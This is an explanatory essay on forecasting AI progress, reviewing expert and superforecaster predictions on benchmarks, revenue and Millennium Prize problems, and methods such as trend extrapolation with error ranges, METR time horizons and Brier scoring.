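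The third survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), covered 2,778 researchers. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median from the survey a year before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the date for automating every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116. Nobody can check these dates yet, and Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration. But they found the same movement towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Forecasters who use all the evidence should move their dates later roughly as often as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that they have been slow to respond to it.

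### The tournament of 2022

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate. Others were *superforecasters*, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores.

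Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
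| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How strongly this favours the experts depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply about a one in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000, which would favour the experts by about 65 to one. If Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which the experts put at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent, a ratio of less than four to one. The true ratio is probably much nearer the lower figure, because the same advances in language models produced all four outcomes.

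Experts were also more hopeful than superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.60 million tonnes that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may expect more of their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field is moving fast.

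Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which such rules predict well. On the AI benchmarks, however, the no-change rule would have failed badly. The median of people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than continuing the trend.

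The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn whose views about human extinction to trust. They found almost no relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the long-term risks, so a correct forecast about MATH gave no extra reason to trust a forecaster's view on whether AI will destroy humanity.

### Forecasting one year ahead

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The respondents were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, above 10 per cent.

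| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's baseline | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
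| FrontierMath: very hard problems with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks. They were almost exactly right about two, somewhat low on OSWorld and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Their worst miss was on Cybench, where some had not looked at the trend and many thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some reasoned that companies train hard for that test and that scores usually pass quickly through the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks those arguments were sound and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81 per cent.

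The revenue forecast is the most interesting failure, because it was too low even though these enthusiasts were more likely than most people to expect too much. Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting level of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true rate at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting level and removed about 40 per cent of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was closer to 4.8 times.

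They overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. A few expected job losses and fear of AI to push it above 5 per cent, but it barely moved. So people who predicted the next year's test scores well underestimated what customers would pay for and expected a political reaction too soon.

The survey also asked about OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance that the company would raise its rating for hacking and a 65 per cent chance that it would raise its rating for models acting on their own, and it raised both. They gave only a 30 per cent chance of a higher rating for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but OpenAI raised that one too. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a new threat, but they underestimated how much it could help someone with basic training, which was also enough to raise the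 rating.

People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate on these questions as those who expected it later. The two groups may disagree more about how much benchmark scores matter outside the test than about what next year's scores will be.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and more regular exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel gathers monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Forecasters can explain their reasoning, so readers can look for the argument behind a failed forecast.

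Even a careful expert survey can include a confusing question. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented 23 per cent as the experts' probability of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for events. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

The question about mathematics was easier to understand. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had since solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another.

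LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The three groups gave similar answers, but individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50 per cent by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 per cent or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave 95 per cent or more and the least confident tenth gave 10 per cent or less.

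Other forecasters expected a longer wait. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than a thousand AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median in mid-2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. In November 2025, 230 people answering isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, gave a 38 per cent chance that AI rather than people would solve the next one.

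### Two solutions in eleven weeks

On 8 September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down in a finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its system proved that such a flow can break down, by constructing a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and spins ever faster. A computer then checked every step of the proof in Lean, a language precise enough to allow this.

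Even OpenAI seems to have been surprised. It set a new internal model to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The Navier-Stokes solution took about 88 hours, and the group of AI agents that found it grew to about 10,000 working at once.

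Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the solution a massive result but notes that it is controversial. One mathematical objection is that OpenAI's solution applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, although the official wording of the problem allows this. Scientific American concluded that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts had imagined it without the force and might call this a loophole.

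That dispute soon mattered less to the forecasts, because on 20 November the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved as well. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero, but it also describes how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by supposing that each whole number *x* has a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the actual count of primes up to *n* never differs from the count this rule predicts by much more than the square root of *n*. Up to a million, the rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The gap of about 130 is well under 1,000, the square root of a million.

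Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. Alpöge wrote that he had brought Claude to the right starting point through a simpler setting where two ideas combined, and that Claude had then far outpaced him.

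Forecasts of when the Riemann Hypothesis would be proved were too late almost up to the day of the announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that this comparison is slightly unfair because many members rarely update their answers, and that their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035 but nowhere near 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed 2050. When someone asked Claude about a 40-day window, it gave the proof a 0.05 per cent chance.

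After Navier–Stokes, superforecasters on the expert panel gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One solution in 25 years implies a chance of little more than 1 per cent over such a short period, so they had already raised their odds roughly tenfold. Aaronson had raised his too. The night before the announcement, a dinner companion asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. He said not to be sure, because AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis weeks earlier.

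### What the doubters argued

The panel's doubters had often pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. That is a *base rate*, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more was about 9 per cent by the end of 2027, 19 per cent by the end of 2030 and 46 per cent by the end of 2040.

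The first two figures nearly match the median expert's 10 and 20 per cent. The typical expert therefore gave AI about the same odds of finding a solution this decade as someone who had never heard of AI would have given to anybody finding one. The match is partly luck, because the experts reasoned in many different ways, but it suggests that they expected AI to add very little to the ordinary pace of mathematics before 2030.

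Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, thought even one solution in 25 years was too generous a rate. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he noted that the problems are on average about a hundred years old. One solution in seven hundred problem-years would imply about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining six is solved by 2030. That calculation is also flawed, because it counts all the years these problems went unsolved, and Clay chose them because they were still open. Equally famous problems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, had been solved just before Clay drew up the list.

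Neither rate could have given the right answer, because both measured how fast human mathematicians work. If all 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done a century of continuous work. A base rate is a good starting point when future cases resemble past ones, but the question here was whether a new kind of mathematician would change the rate.

Other doubters argued from the nature of the problems. A mathematician on the panel wrote that gifted students have an afternoon to solve Olympiad questions with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. This was true, but AI went from Olympiad gold to Navier–Stokes in only fourteen months. Doubters also noted, correctly, that AI solved less than a tenth of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, but this was little help in predicting the following year's progress. According to Todd, the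 best score on the main FrontierMath test rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026.

Some thought the current type of AI could never do it. They wrote that language models only match patterns, that the task would need entirely new designs, or that nobody knew how to train a model to do mathematics beyond the level of the people setting the problems. These reasons proved the most clearly wrong. Optimists on the panel had expected improved language models, working with people and with proof checkers such as Lean, to be enough, and the Riemann proof was produced in much that way.

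The claim that such problems need deep new concepts is harder to assess. Tao said in March 2026 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says the proof combines ideas from different parts of number theory in ways that amazed him. But it is so long and rough that mathematicians will need months to judge how original it is. The problem may have needed new ideas, as the doubters said, but AI may have helped to supply them, which the doubters thought it could not do.

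The optimists had relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Mayland, who forecast 40 per cent by 2030 and 80 per cent by 2040, called the remark the biggest influence on his forecast. Most doubters ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was right about the problem and off by about two months on the date, though a rival company solved it. He knew what his mathematicians were working on, and the doubters had no comparable information, but one correct forecast doesn't make company leaders reliable.

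One of the doubters' reasons, the delay before a proof is officially recognised, has held up completely. The panel counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, it took seven years. A "yes" for 2027 therefore required publication before the end of 2025, and Mayland cut his 2027 forecast to 2 per cent. The Navier–Stokes proof came out in September 2026, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no".

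The median expert's 10 per cent for 2027 greatly underestimated what AI could do, but was still too high for the question asked, because of the waiting period. A doubter who thought AI hopeless at mathematics and gave 1 per cent will score better for 2027 than an optimist who foresaw everything except that period. The panel's scores for 2030 will be a better test, if the Clay Institute has decided by then.

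### How much the misses prove

The Millennium result alone can't show that the median expert judged badly, but it is evidence about which experts to believe. It favours those who gave at least a 50 per cent chance by 2030 over those who gave 10 per cent or less, by a factor of five or more. This comparison is imperfect because some of the low forecasts reflected the Clay Institute's procedural requirements rather than doubts about AI.

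The surprises also have much in common. MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems are all mathematics, where a computer can often check answers, so models can be trained on whether their answers are right. Someone who underestimated this training method would have underestimated progress on all four, and the four are weaker evidence about tasks whose results are hard to check.

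Outside mathematics, the record is more mixed. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) revisits a detailed picture of 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024, and that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then act as agents. He was wrong to expect the internet to split into ideological camps, and AI propaganda grew less than he had feared. Researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to fold laundry by 2021 and to beat the best human players of Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened when Alexander graded the survey's forecasts in 2023.

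The tournament of 2022 and the survey for 2025 are better evidence than any list of famous failures, because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported every result available at the time. The tournament's AI forecasts were all too low, while some of the survey's were too low and others too high. The Riemann hypothesis is a fairer example than most. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, points out that it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI's admirers picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. But few of the people who named it attached a date or a probability.

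Timing creates a bias that is harder to correct. A forecast for 2035 can already have proved too slow, as the one for the Riemann hypothesis did, but no one can show before 2035 that it was too fast. Any tally of long-range forecasts taken today will therefore tend to suggest that people expected too little progress. Forecasts whose dates have passed are a fairer sample, and some of these predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. He also cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that many readers thought wildly fast when it appeared in 2025.

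Todd made the usual error of underestimating progress, though he expected faster progress than most of the panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score within four months. He gave a 7 per cent chance to a solution to a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He attributes his underestimation partly to assuming a rate between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one, when the faster one continued. Like most forecasters, he was right that AI would have no large effect on employment or national income by now. He forecast that AI companies' revenue would be $225 billion a year at the end of 2026, which may turn out too high.

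People can easily overcorrect after a miss this large. Betting markets had put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 at 5 per cent. A week after the Riemann announcement, they put it above 50 per cent, with a 16 per cent chance that it would happen in the 37 days left in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the 5 per cent was too low and the jump was an overreaction.

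## How to correct a forecast of progress

The bettors who raised their probability of a solution to P versus NP tenfold in a week knew they had been wrong, but they had no rule for how much to change their estimate. A forecaster can work out such a rule for a quantity measured every year, using the size of past errors to estimate how large a surprise to expect.

### Extending a trend with its errors

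Doyne Farmer and François Lafond set out the method in *How predictable is technological progress?* They take the logarithm of a technology's cost in each year, so that a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. They then average the last *m* yearly changes in the logarithm and assume it will change by that average in each of the next *h* years.

The forecast will miss for two reasons. Every year brings some luck, such as a price war or a shortage of materials, and the next year's cost starts from wherever that luck left it. If σ is the typical size of these yearly shocks on the logarithmic scale, *h* years of them add σ²*h* to the variance, which is the average squared error. The average change is also only an estimate, because the *m* past years had luck of their own. The forecaster repeats that mistake in each of the *h* years, which adds σ²*h*²/*m*. The total is

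σ²(*h* + *h*²/*m*).

The two parts of the error are equal when a forecaster looks as far ahead (*h*) as the data go back (*m*). If they look further ahead, most of the error will come from misjudging the trend.

Solar panels, for example, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. If σ is 0.15, the price typically strays about 15 per cent from the trend in a year. With 33 past changes, the variance ten years ahead is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/33), or 0.29, so the standard deviation is 0.54. The central forecast for 2023 is about 30 cents. A 95 per cent range extends roughly two standard deviations each way on a logarithmic scale, which means dividing and multiplying the central forecast by 2.9. The range is therefore 10 cents to 87 cents, which just includes a small rise from the 2013 price.

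With only five past changes, the range would be 6 cents to $1.51. Even that is too narrow, because five changes are too few to estimate σ reliably. The full formula corrects for this by multiplying the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it when *m* is 5.

Technologies that improve faster are harder to predict. In Farmer and Lafond's data, computer memory became about 36 per cent cheaper each year, but σ was 0.38. The central forecast over ten years is that memory becomes 90 times cheaper, with a 95 per cent range of 6 to about 1,300 times.

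Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each looking up to twenty years ahead and using only the data available at the time. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula implies, once they allowed for good and bad years coming in runs. With that allowance, they put the chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5 per cent, while the simple formula with a σ of 0.15 gives about 1 per cent.

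Their test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record, dropping thirteen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the ranges are probably too narrow for a technology that has only just started to improve. The method also doesn't account for limits on improvement, so it will predict too much progress for a technology that follows an S-curve.

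An *experience curve* forecasts cost from the total amount produced rather than from the date. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. If that percentage is 20 and production to date doubles every two years, cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. So when production grows at a steady percentage rate, an experience curve gives the same forecast as extending the cost trend over time. That may be why *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's rule was only slightly more accurate than extending the trend, and that the two were usually wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

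The experience curve is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels, because it gives an estimate of how much cheaper they would get if people built more of them. That estimate holds only if building more panels lowers their cost. Cheaper panels also sell better, and the curve would look much the same if lower prices increased production but production had no effect on cost.

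### The doubling time hidden in a forecast

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure of AI progress similar to price per watt. It is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then estimated how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. Its 80 per cent horizon, defined the same way, is always shorter.

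A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have dropped to four months in 2024.

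On 20 April 2026, with about 8.4 months left in the year, the longest 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what its panel expected that horizon to be by the end of the year. The doubling time implied by such a forecast is the time available divided by the number of doublings needed to get from the starting value to the forecast.

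| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80 per cent horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 8.4 months |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Trend since 2019 | 3.4 hours | 7 months |
| Possible faster trend from 2024 | 6.4 hours | 4 months |

The median expert had in effect chosen the older trend. An expert who chose it deliberately needed a reason to expect the faster growth of recent years to stop.

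The experts' other answers are harder to defend. Their median date for an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight requires about one and a quarter doublings, which would take until the autumn of 2027 at the seven-month rate. Reaching eight hours in the middle of 2030 instead implies a doubling time of almost three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some may have doubted that anyone would still be measuring horizons this way. But anyone who gave both answers was predicting a sudden slowdown, perhaps without noticing.

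On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes (3.1 hours) for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result hardly favours either trend, because starting from 1.5 hours, the slow trend gives 1.6 hours on that date and the fast one 1.7. The record changes only when METR tests a new model, and the 1.5 hours was probably already out of date. The new figure does change the starting point for the forecast. From 3.1 hours in May, the slow trend reaches 6.7 hours by the end of the year, and the fast one reaches 12.

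Measured growth rates also depend heavily on the dates chosen. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of the 50 per cent horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. The doubling time from then to April 2026 is 4.6 months, but extending the period to the May result shortens it to 3.1 months. METR revised its test in between, so neither figure is exact, but one new model shouldn't change a forecaster's estimate of the trend by a third.

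By the summer the test was running out of hard tasks. In June METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, though it judged the advance roughly on trend. In November METR released a new version of the test with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and warn that they are also getting harder to measure.

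Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how this affects the error range. In January, when the best 50 per cent horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent range of 15 to 40. Her later paper, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), reports that a model released in February already scored about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent range for that measurement ran from 5.3 hours to 66. She raised her year-end forecast to more than 100 hours, partly because models were already completing some well-specified projects that would take people months. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by December requires a doubling about every three and a half months, but if the true horizon in February was nearer 66 hours, less than one doubling would be enough.

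The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This is expected, because if every human time were double the true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, and the line on the logarithmic chart would shift without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for example because METR had hired better programmers for the hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test whether the error grew in this way.

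The same proportional increase in time horizon may also be harder at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth while models were passing through that range may have come from measuring progress in task length.

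A forecaster should also check that the measured tasks resemble the ones that matter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the extrapolated horizons are estimates, but an error in METR's human times as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered would explain only a small part of a gap that size.

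### Tasks with no trend to extend

If every model scores zero on a task, extrapolating from those scores predicts zero forever. Ege Erdil (2025) builds a broader objection on this in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI. He accepts that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do a little. But he expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so a forecaster who looks only at current abilities will miss most of the impact.

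His evidence is that earlier forecasters kept mistaking the AI of their day for AI in general. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne expected computers to do well at jobs whose rules a programmer could write down. A few years later, when the best systems learned to make predictions from labelled examples, some economists described AI as cheap prediction. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, and it left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions.

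Erdil thinks the economist Daron Acemoglu repeated the mistake in 2024, when he estimated that AI would raise output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. In his calculation, AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and automation would be worth the cost in 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Productivity on those tasks would rise by about 17.6 per cent, and multiplying the two gives 0.8 per cent. Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a slightly better chatbot, but not for the AI that exists in ten years.

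Changing one number at a time shows how much the objection affects the answer. If AI could do 60 per cent of tasks instead of 20, the answer would be 2.4 per cent. If it could do every task and nothing else changed, the answer would be only about 4 per cent. So Acemoglu and people who expect an economic transformation disagree mostly about how many tasks are worth automating and how much is saved on each. Those numbers would also rise if AI became much cheaper and better, but a forecaster has to argue for that separately.

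For tasks that AI can't do at all, Erdil starts with the brain's computing power, which is perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ operations by the age of thirty. AI companies passed that total for a single model around 2023, but they lacked a way of learning as good as the brain's. Erdil calculates that evolution used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one. He assumes that people have so far used at most 10³⁰ on the same search, and that each power of ten between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ is equally likely to be the amount required. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20 per cent chance of success. He halves this because the model may be wrong, to get a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the real chance is higher, since engineers can make up for a worse learning method with more computing.

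The weak point is that no observation supports the equal weights or fixes either end of the range. If people have used only 10²⁶ so far, the 20 per cent becomes 16. If 10⁴⁰ would be enough, it becomes 30. The brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but that is little help in predicting when anyone will build it. Fusion researchers knew from the Sun, and later from the hydrogen bomb, that fusion was possible, yet their forecasts were wrong by decades. Erdil's examples are also all of people who expected too little. In 1957, Herbert Simon looked beyond what computers could then do, as Erdil recommends, and wrongly predicted that one would win the world chess championship within ten years.

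Erdil expected AI to reach human level early in scientific reasoning, because evolution gave people especially efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for reasoning scientifically. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit this well, although AI was already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, so extending the trend would also have given an at least partly correct forecast. Other evidence suggests the gaps are closing more slowly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

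A more practical remedy is to grade such tasks on a scale instead of as pass or fail. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Under pass-or-fail scoring, every model would get a zero. But the staff rated newer models as "borderline above the bar" for this kind of work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Grades like these can reveal a trend before the first success. They are subjective, so it helps if the graders don't know which model or year a design came from.

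### Combining forecasts and keeping score

Once a forecaster has two or three estimates, the usual advice is to average them, but the result depends on the method. If three people give an event chances of 10, 20 and 60 per cent, the mean is 30 per cent and the median is 20. The median is safer when one person may have misread the question, but it ignores how confident the third person is, and that person may know something the others don't. For quantities that grow by percentages, averaging the logarithms is better. Combining 3.4 hours and 6.4 hours this way gives 4.7 hours.

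But 4.7 hours may be a forecast that nobody believes. If either the old trend or the new one will continue, the horizon will probably end up near one of their two figures rather than between them. Todd's forecast was too low partly because it used a rate between two trends, and the faster one continued. A forecaster would do better to write down both forecasts, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as results come in.

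Averaging also helps only if people make different mistakes. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several signals, such as surveys, prediction markets, trends in computing power and test scores, because each has its own faults. They find the general shift towards earlier dates more convincing because independent methods agree on it. I would give that agreement somewhat less weight, because the researchers who answer surveys also follow the markets, and nearly everyone has seen METR's chart, so their forecasts can all move together for a single reason.

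The review also recommends forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, which produce results in months instead of decades. A simple way to score such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 10 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.81. An answer of 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better to answer 50 per cent every time.

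Milestones need replacing because leading tests often become too easy within two years. Milestones may also be a poor guide to the distant questions people care about most, as results from the 2022 tournament showed for human extinction.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are an AI system completing a several-week software project on its own, and AI carrying out more than half of AI research. If these events are written down, nobody can claim afterwards that they were always expected or never mattered. Sarma and colleagues also want more conditional forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance still doesn't know whether a new law would lower that to 10 per cent or only to 19.

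A useful record of a forecast includes the starting value and its date. The 2025 forecast of AI companies' revenue was wrong partly because its starting figure was months old, and something similar probably happened with the horizon of 1.5 hours. The record should also state which trend the forecaster relied on and why they expected it to continue, so that a later reader can tell which of the two failed.

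Cotra's forecast is a good example in most ways. She published a range as well as a single number, and revised it in public after seven weeks. But she only went back to it because of a surprising result. People who review their forecasts only after surprises will tend to revise too often and too far, because they never take uneventful months into account. Setting review dates in advance avoids this.

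### Corrections that went too far

T. Baron Russell thought forecasters had been too cautious. In the preface to *A Hundred Years Hence: The Expectations of an Optimist* (1905), he wrote that "there is more likelihood of error in timidity than in boldness". He recalled a competent electrician who had told him that electricity could never be stored, when the principle of the storage battery was already known.

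Russell also thought that progress was speeding up. He argued that the world had changed far more between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, and more in the 1890s than in the first decade of the nineteenth century. He expected the acceleration to continue, and tried to predict only what existing trends justified. Some of his predictions are specific enough to check against what happened.

| Russell's prediction | What happened |
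|---|---|
| The early twentieth century would be an age of "wave manipulation", with wireless telegraphy only the first step | Right. Radio, television and radar followed |
| Population would increase greatly | Right. The world's population roughly quadrupled by 2005 |
| People would give up artificial birth control | Wrong. It became normal in most countries |
| Within a few years, people would get electricity straight from coal, without furnaces or steam engines | Wrong. Coal power stations still burn coal to make steam |
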